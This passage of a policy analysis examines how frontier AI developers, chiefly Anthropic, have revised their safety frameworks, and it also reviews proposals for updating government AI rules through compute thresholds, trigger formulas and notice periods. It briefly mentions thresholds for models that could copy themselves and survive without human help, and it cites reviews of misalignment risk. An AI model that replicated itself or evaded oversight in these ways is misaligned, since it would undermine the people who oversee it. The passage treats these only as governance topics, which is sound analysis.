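| 3.4, July 2026 | 1½ | Automated research threshold changed again; fewer staff guaranteed to see unredacted risk reports | The old wording left a case unclear; some information was too sensitive |

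Anthropic's 2024 revision is a rare case of a rule-maker finding that the interval between assessments was too short. Assessing its models every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic also stopped specifying tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

In the same change log, Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But in the first version, the company had promised to pause training or delay release whenever safety measures fell behind. In the second, it said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed safeguards that were not ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account.

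The timing of version 2.2 is awkward for Anthropic, which narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and first applied it eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's argument for the change may well be right, since tricking a model into helping is probably easier than stealing it. But the change log contains no new evidence for this argument, and Anthropic could have made the same argument months earlier.

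Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was a complete rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

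Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old promise already had an escape clause. Since version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. It could have kept the promise and waited to see whether it needed the clause. Williams and Freund prefer the rewrite, because using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. Their first reaction was negative, but they came to value the risk reports, which cover models used only inside the company as well as released ones. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections, but they still think the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

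By Zhu's count, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework weakened 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped the pause commitment, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

### Changing the threshold for automated research

In 2026, Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research more than any other. Version 2.2 of its safety framework would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

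Anthropic described the April changes to its safety framework as "mostly clarificatory". Zhu compared the old and new versions and found five material changes, four of which weakened the framework. Readers could see all five because Anthropic had published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, but they couldn't tell from it whether two of the changes strengthened or weakened the framework.

Under the July version, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace steady. This clarification is reasonable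 for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also narrows the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revised wording took effect. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. The result was so close that a small change of wording could decide whether they had.

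On 10 November, within four months of rewording the threshold, Anthropic told investors that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement. If the rewording was meant to avoid the threshold, it failed. The policy now calls for ambitious security research, detailed logging of AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour and risk reports with outside review, but not for a pause.

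On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This supports the claim that a company can act cautiously without having promised to. But the pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it whenever it likes, and it doesn't cover development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

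Google DeepMind, by contrast, made a similar threshold less specific. Its February 2025 framework covered AI that "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020 to 2024. In September 2025, DeepMind removed the example, replaced the dates with "historical rates" and cut "can". It said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The new threshold covered only acceleration that had already happened, so DeepMind could not have declared it met on the basis of future models, as Anthropic did with its own threshold. Without a number, the threshold is also hard to prove wrong, so DeepMind will have less need to correct it.

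### Correction or retreat?

Companies wrote the first frameworks before anyone knew how dangerous capabilities would appear or how to test for them, so some of the thresholds were bound to be wrong. Anthropic's first version required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify those safeguards. Keeping the requirement would have taken staff away from more serious risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal post defending the 2026 rewrite, says the company had always been free to revise its policy, though readers could easily read it as "binding ourselves to the mast".

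Much of the policy's value came from that impression. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the most reason to change the promise. If outsiders expect that change, they should give the promise little weight from the start, as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

The test applied earlier to chip policy also works here. The test is whether a company with unchanged goals would have made the same revision after learning something new. The longer testing interval passes, because Anthropic had tried the shorter one and found that it harmed the work. The 2025 security change is a doubtful case. Version 3.0 mostly fails, because competition between developers was already known and the first version had a narrow exception for it. Anthropic could reply that it had learned how unlikely strong regulation was, but that is a new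 fact about politics, not about the danger of its models.

Nobody appears to have measured whether these revisions reduced trust. Williams and Freund report that some people lost confidence in Anthropic's promises, but they describe complaints and give no survey or other data. Surveys of staff and customers before and after a revision would be better evidence. Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would follow Anthropic in loosening their frameworks, but the results so far are mixed. In the revisions published between April and July 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened slightly more existing commitments than they weakened, while xAI and Naver weakened more than twice as many as they strengthened. Meta changed its response to high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but only six weeks after Anthropic's rewrite, so it may have decided independently.

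### Making the difference visible

A complete change log is the safeguard that takes the least effort. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Laws that require companies to explain framework changes do not require this much detail. Longer explanations did little to help readers find the changes, though companies that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unmentioned. Such a log would have shown readers that OpenAI had dropped its commitment on outside access, but it would not have prevented OpenAI from dropping it.

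Advance notice would give staff, customers and regulators time to object. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. If it had been required to give 60 days' notice, its May 2025 security change could not have applied until July, well after the release of Claude Opus 4. Nobody could have used that notice to stockpile, the way buyers of AI chips can.

Outside approval would be a stronger check, but how strong depends on what the outsiders can see and publish. Currently, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outside evaluators review the risk reports but have no vote on the policy. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but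 it removed nothing. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. An outside body with the same access could approve or reject a revision, but the public would have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

A rule against loosening a commitment after a model reaches the threshold would address the objection most directly. The rule would need to apply before the model reaches the threshold, or companies would loosen their commitments just beforehand, as Anthropic did in May 2025. It would also give companies a reason to deny that they had reached a threshold, a problem Anthropic says its old policy had, according to Williams and Freund. The rule would therefore work better if someone outside the company decided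 when a model had reached the threshold. It would also work better if the company could still replace a safeguard with an equally strong one.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current. Its next revision will be informative because the company has declared the automated research threshold met, so any loosening of that part of the policy would come after the commitment had started to bind.

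## Proposals for updating frontier AI rules

Many researchers want governments to set the rules for frontier AI and decide in advance how those rules will change, partly because companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks whenever they like. These researchers disagree about how much lawmakers should settle now rather than later.

### Updating as the default

Jonathan Wiener, who helped write the survey of agency reviews discussed earlier, makes the broadest case for regular revision. His *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* gives four reasons: regulators know little about new technologies at first, the technologies keep changing, their best and worst outcomes can be extreme, and companies react to the rules, sometimes by evading them. If no revision is planned, a rule continues to reflect the judgement officials made when they knew least about the technology.

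California's expert working group on frontier AI took a similar view in its 2025 report. It advised lawmakers to plan for updating a threshold's number and also for replacing the measure behind it, which US officials were slow to do with MTOPS.

Supporters argue that companies can cope with revisions if they know how and when these can happen, despite the objection that nobody can plan around a law that keeps changing. They favour laws that specify which parts regulators may change on their own and let both national authorities and the central regulator start a review. After a review, officials would have to propose a change or publish their reasons for not making one. This requirement would add little work, and it might have helped at the US highway safety agency, which studied its old rules for years without adjusting any that its staff could recall.

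Updating also depends on officials learning something between revisions, and for some of the worst risks they may not. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert companies' danger thresholds into common numbers. For cyberattacks, they could use loss surveys, breach reports and tests on simulated networks, so new data can correct a wrong estimate. For biological weapons, they found almost no modern attacks and concluded that nobody could check experts' estimates against real outcomes. Yearly updates should therefore steadily improve a rule on cyberattacks, while updates to a rule on biological weapons would mostly follow changes in expert opinion.

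Wiener recommends scenario planning for extreme outcomes. It can prepare officials for a disaster, but they can't use it to estimate how likely one is. The first version of a rule for these risks has to be cautious, because officials might not get evidence that it needs revising until a disaster happens.

Regular updating reduces losses from outdated rules but raises compliance and administrative costs. A legislature that makes updating the default must also pay people to gather evidence and revise the rules.

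### Broad duties that seldom change

Legislators can avoid many revisions by leaving technical details out of the law. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its result, such as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition would still make sense if developers replaced all their current tests and training methods.

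The EU, by contrast, added training-compute thresholds to the AI Act. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, considers them a significant departure from the technology-neutral duties in the original draft.

Broad duties can also work faster than detailed rules. A developer legally required to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm has to respond to a new danger as soon as it finds one, whereas under a detailed rule it could wait for the regulator to list that danger. A broad duty also avoids giving companies an exact line to design around, as Nvidia did with the H20.

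But someone still has to write guidance on what reasonable care means, and that guidance needs revising too. It may also come late, as the EU's technical standards did. Officials can change guidance faster than a statute, but with less scrutiny. Exporters spent a year unsure what BIS's 2025 announcement on chips had left in force. If nobody writes guidance, companies learn what the duty required when a court decides a case, possibly years after the conduct.

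This approach therefore reduces the burden of revising statutes but makes their meaning less certain. The few large frontier developers can probably manage that uncertainty, but smaller companies that use AI would find it much harder. Even a broad duty must specify which developers it covers, and rules for frontier AI have usually done this with a numerical threshold.

### Waiting to legislate

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) applies option value to governments. A legislature that passes a law gives up the chance to pass a better one later with more information. He therefore thinks a growing gap between technology and law is often a reason to wait. He also argues that AI is still regulated in the meantime, citing more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other governance documents, as well as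 consumer protection and product recall powers.

Suppose a rule would cost society 10 to put in place, and there is an even chance that a year's experience will show it to be useless. Adopting the rule now wastes 5 on average. Waiting a year avoids that waste, but if the rule turns out to be needed, society will have suffered a year of harm that the rule would have prevented. Waiting is better if that harm is less than 10.

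Colorado's repeatedly postponed AI law is good evidence for Rinehart's view. If legislators had waited, companies would not have spent effort preparing for requirements that never applied.

The argument for waiting is weaker when the harm could be very large or irreversible, because a year of harm may far outweigh the burden of the rule. A legislature might also need a year or so to pass a bill, and AI models can improve a great deal in that time. Rinehart concedes that the government's option to act later creates uncertainty for companies, and that many of them would prefer a clear federal law.

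Waiting also helps only if legislators learn something in the meantime, and a few companies hold much of the information they need. A law that required companies only to report test results and incidents would cost little, and it would make it more worthwhile to wait before imposing more expensive duties. Rinehart should find such a law easier to accept than most regulation, since he argues that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

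### Writing the next rule in advance

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislators pass laws now for several possible futures. If AI caused heavy job losses, for example, higher unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich would take effect automatically, while job growth would trigger different measures. Other rules would tighten gradually as models became more capable. A law might also ban developers from training models on material about human psychological weaknesses once a model reached a set score on a test.

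AI companies already make "if-then" commitments of this kind in their safety frameworks. Skladany considers them insufficient because they bind only some developers, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is safe enough.

Skladany expects such laws to make regulation more stable, since developers would know beforehand what legal changes each advance in AI would trigger. Kydland and Prescott's argument allows this kind of predictable change. Legislators may also find it easier to agree on a response to mass unemployment before they know who will lose their jobs.

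However, legislators can only write branches for events they foresee. Before ChatGPT, few would have included one for general-purpose models. Legislators would also be drafting each branch years before it applied, when they knew less. Skladany considers the freedom to amend branches at any time an advantage, but every amendment would remove some of the promised stability.

Advance legislation suits events that official statistics already measure well and responses that governments know how to carry out. Unemployment is a good candidate, though officials would struggle to prove that AI had caused a rise in it. AI capabilities are a poorer candidate because the tests for them stop being useful so quickly. Legislating in advance makes the government's next step more predictable, but it also raises the risk that the step will be wrong.

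### Reviews by date or by trigger

Instead of changing the rule automatically, a trigger can start a review. Anterola and colleagues offer an unusually precise one for the danger that AI will greatly speed up AI research. They wanted a minimum standard consistent with the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published. They settled on progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months:

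(rise in score / years between models) / reference rate ≥ 5

The score comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The reference rate is the company's own yearly gain over a fixed past period, such as 2024. The period must stay fixed, because a reference rate that rose with recent progress would hide a steady acceleration. The formula compares a model that sets a new company record with an earlier record-setting model that the same company released at least three months before.

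The paper applies the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 with a score of 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so the gain was equivalent to 43.6 points a year. The reference rate is 16.4 points a year, based on two older Anthropic models that were 16 points and 357 days apart. The ratio is therefore 2.7, well short of the five needed to set off the trigger. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to reach that threshold.

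The proposed trigger is a ratio of five because three months at five times the normal pace gives a company a year of extra progress. A year at double the normal pace, which is roughly Anthropic's own threshold, gives the same amount. But a company that kept up a ratio of 2.7 for a year would gain 1.7 years of extra progress without setting off the trigger. A better formula would add up the extra progress over any period of up to a year. By that measure, Anthropic gained about 0.6 of a year between Opus 4.5 and Mythos.

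Measurement error could also set off the trigger by mistake. Suppose a company is improving at four times the same reference rate and releases two models 91 days apart. The true gain is about 16 points, and the trigger requires 20. If each score is typically wrong by 2 points in either direction, the measured gain has about a 7% chance of reaching 20. With six months between the models, the chance falls to about 0.2%, because the gain is larger but the errors are the same size. If the older models were really 16 points apart but the tests showed 13, the reference rate would be too low, and a true ratio of 4.1 would appear as five.

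Release dates can also distort the measured ratio. A company improving at a steady 2.5 times the reference rate might finish a model in October, hold it until January, then finish and release the next one in April. The second model contains six months of progress, but the release dates are three months apart, so the measured ratio is five. A company could also delay a release to avoid the trigger. If it gained 21 points in 91 days, the ratio would be 5.1, but waiting another month would lower it to 3.9. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, which might require outside audits.

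The regulator would also have to specify one version of the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The difference between this score and Mythos's 161 is meaningless, because Anthropic calculated Mythos's score from a different selection of tests.

A calendar review has none of these measurement problems. It makes it easier to predict when a rule may change, but leads to more unnecessary reviews and longer waits when the technology changes suddenly. A trigger reduces those two problems but makes the timing harder to predict, and it adds the expense of testing and of disputes over the results. Regulators could combine them by reviewing the rule every year and letting a trigger bring the next review forward. A false alarm wastes some officials' time if the trigger only starts a review, but could delay a company's product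 for months if the trigger imposes new duties automatically, as Skladany proposes.

### A fixed or a moving compute threshold

The EU and California both use a fixed amount of training compute to decide which models need the most attention. A legislature could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models each definition would cover.

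| Models covered | Forecast (90% range) | Median | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations, as in the EU | 103 to 306 | 165 | Total by end of 2028 |
| Above 10²⁶ operations, as in California | 45 to 148 | 81 | Total by end of 2028 |
| At least a tenth of the largest training run | 6 to 35 | 14 to 16 | Each year from 2025 to 2028 |

The counts for the fixed thresholds include every model released by the end of 2028, while the count for the moving threshold includes only one year's releases, so the difference is smaller than it looks. But the number of new models above a fixed threshold grows every year, while the number above the moving threshold stays about the same. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more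 than 200 by 2030.

Nobody appears to have published a complete count for 2026 to check these forecasts against. A public list from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has 33 models above 10²⁵, but none newer than mid-2025. That agrees with the roughly 30 that Kumar and Manning counted in April 2025, but they also used Epoch's data. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. This fits the forecast of rapid growth but is too vague to confirm it.

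It is difficult to count the models above the threshold, even among older models. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it lists another 22 models that might be above the threshold. The largest training run on the list is Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have covered six of the listed models, plus up to eight for which Epoch gives no figure.

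A moving threshold reduces the work of revising the number and exempts developers who have fallen behind. It also fits the advice in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, to target the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But it makes planning harder, because whether the law covered a developer's model would depend on what competitors trained, perhaps in secret. One enormous training run could also release every other company from its duties at once.

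A regulator could avoid most of this by publishing a compute threshold each January and keeping it for the year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run in January would be about a fiftieth of the largest run by December. If the regulator instead set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run expected by midyear, it would begin the year at about 22% of the largest run and end at about 4%. The regulator would need confidential reports from developers, since many no longer disclose their training compute.

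Neither kind of threshold fixes the weakness of training compute as a measure of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier with a 12-month cutoff, partly because the compute used in the first stage of training has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Developers now gain more capability from later training and from letting a model work longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the regimes it surveyed imposes duties based on the compute used to answer. It cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier model below a training threshold, including reusing parts of existing models. A threshold that updates automatically could keep a failing measure in use, as the frequent increases in the MTOPS limit may have done.

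Regulators who use a moving threshold also assume that a model becomes less dangerous when others overtake it. This is reasonable for duties to look for unknown dangers, because those should appear in the leading models first. It is wrong for known dangers, because a model that can help someone make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when more people can afford to run it. Duties to guard against a known danger should therefore depend on what the model can do, rather than how it compares with other models.

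### Which layers to change often

In the revision-interval model, regulators should revise a rule more often if the technology quickly makes it outdated and if changing it imposes little burden. These conditions vary between parts of the same law, so a single interval will be wrong for most parts. The following division is a judgement, since no study has measured the best interval for each part.

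| Part of the rules | Who changes it | How often | Cost it lowers | Cost it raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | A technical agency | Whenever tests wear out, perhaps twice a year | Decisions based on useless tests | Results are harder to compare over time |
| Numbers and units of measurement | The regulator, towards an aim set in law | Yearly | Covering the wrong models | Developers near the line must check again |
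| Who is covered and their main duties | The legislature | Every four or five years | Uncertainty for companies that are hiring and building | Gaps when a new kind of system appears |
| Liability and penalties | The legislature | Rarely | Uncertainty about long-term investments | Fixed fines lose their force as companies grow |

Test methods need the most frequent changes. Anterola and colleagues describe a written test on biological threats that no longer distinguishes between leading models because their scores are so high. A harder test of practical virology can still measure some improvement, since the best models score about 52%, against 22% for human experts. A statute that named the first test would already need an amendment. Regulators can keep old and new results more comparable by running both tests for one round.

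Legislators can decide who is covered without locking in a numerical threshold for years. The statute could state the aim, such as covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and let the regulator choose the threshold and its unit. Congress instead wrote a specific unit, MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), into its 1997 law on supercomputer exports.

The same division works for a limit on harm. Anterola and colleagues compare estimated cyber damage with a benchmark of $1 billion a year, taken from SB 53. By their estimate, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in damage a year if anyone could use it online, and about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers could. They call the inputs illustrative, and the first figure ranges from $14 billion to $136 billion depending on how much cybercrime costs today. But the whole range is above the benchmark,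 so the regulator wouldn't need to change its decision every time someone improved the estimate. It should watch the figure for vetted access more closely, because it depends on untested assumptions about how well vetting works.

Penalties should change least often because companies need to know the cost of breaking a rule when they decide how much to spend on following it. A fine set as a share of revenue would stay effective for longer than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

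### When to give notice

Long notice helps chip buyers stockpile, but most safety duties give companies nothing to stockpile. For these duties, several months' notice lowers compliance costs by giving developers time to hire people and build equipment for new testing programmes. It also gives the regulator time to consult, which makes it more likely to catch drafting mistakes. However, more harm may occur before the duties take effect.

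Advance notice of a rule can still cause a rush of releases if companies can escape the rule by releasing a model early. Legislators can prevent this by separating the date that decides which models are covered from the date when the duties begin. For example, a regulator could announce on 1 March that every model released after that day must pass a new test by 1 September. Developers would have six months to prepare, but they would gain nothing by releasing a model in August. If the plan leaked before March, developers could still rush to release models before the cutoff, but they would have weeks to do so instead of months.

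Immediate action makes sense when testers find an unexpected danger in a model that people are already using. The regulator could restrict the dangerous function at once and take comments over the next 90 days. The restriction would then end unless the regulator confirmed it and published its reasons. Acting before taking comments reduces the harm from delay but raises the risk of a mistaken order. A narrow order limits that risk because it contains less to get wrong than a broad rule like BIS's 2022 chip rule.

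### Models already trained

A developer can't undo a training run, so a new rule that applied to every existing model could cause it to lose a large investment. Exempting existing models completely would leave some dangerous ones outside the rule and encourage developers to finish others before the deadline. The EU compromised by giving older general-purpose models a two-year grace period, but a model can go out of use before that period ends.

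A better approach would divide the duties by when a developer can carry them out. Existing models should be exempt from duties that are possible only before or during training, such as notifying the regulator of a planned run or recording where the data came from. Developers can still test a finished model, protect it from theft and report incidents, so these duties should apply to existing models after a grace period of perhaps three to six months. This would reduce the money wasted on training models that can't comply, but it would make old models more expensive to keep in service. Some developers would withdraw a model instead of testing it, and customers who had built products on it would need time to switch.

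New rules are harder to apply to developers who have already published a model's weights, because anyone may have a copy. A rule can require these developers to test the model and warn users of what they find, but it can't make them recall every copy. That is a reason for legislators to decide early how weights may be released, even if they wait on other subjects.

Exemptions also depend on what counts as a new model. Erben and colleagues note that developers now update their models so often that new models are hard to distinguish from modified ones. Ending the exemption at every update would give developers a reason to postpone safety fixes, while never ending it would let them keep improving an exempt model for years. Regulators could end the exemption when a model's test scores rise by a set amount, and state that fixes which only reduce risk never end it.

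### Who may loosen a rule

The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold. Giving one body both powers makes outdated duties easier to remove, but it also gives companies and governments a single body to pressure. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and letting developers contest their classification. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update.

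Countries that want to protect local companies might ask to raise a threshold, and so might researchers who want to correct an outdated number. A published aim for the threshold makes it easier to tell whether raising it is justified. For example, if the threshold is meant to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, raising it carries out the law when it covers 60 models but weakens the law when it covers 12.

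Some legislators may want a one-way rule, under which a regulator could tighten requirements alone but would need a legislative vote to loosen them. This would make commitments more credible, but it would also raise the risk that useless requirements survive, and governments are already bad at removing those. It could also discourage tightening, because a regulator that can't correct a mistake on its own will hesitate to act on early evidence.

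A compromise would let the regulator loosen a requirement after an independent technical body had confirmed the facts behind the change, with 60 days for objections. The confirmation would need legal force, unlike the reports that Congress required before each rise in the supercomputer notice level. The body would judge only factual questions, such as whether a test still works or a danger has proved smaller than expected. The government would have to ask the legislature if it wanted to loosen a rule for trade or diplomatic reasons.

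Individual companies also need a way to ask for relief without changing the rule for everyone. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a developer can ask the Commission to reassess its decision to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The developer must wait at least six months after the decision and give new reasons that have arisen since. This reduces the harm from a mistaken designation. It also adds to the Commission's workload, though the waiting period keeps companies from reopening the same argument every few weeks.
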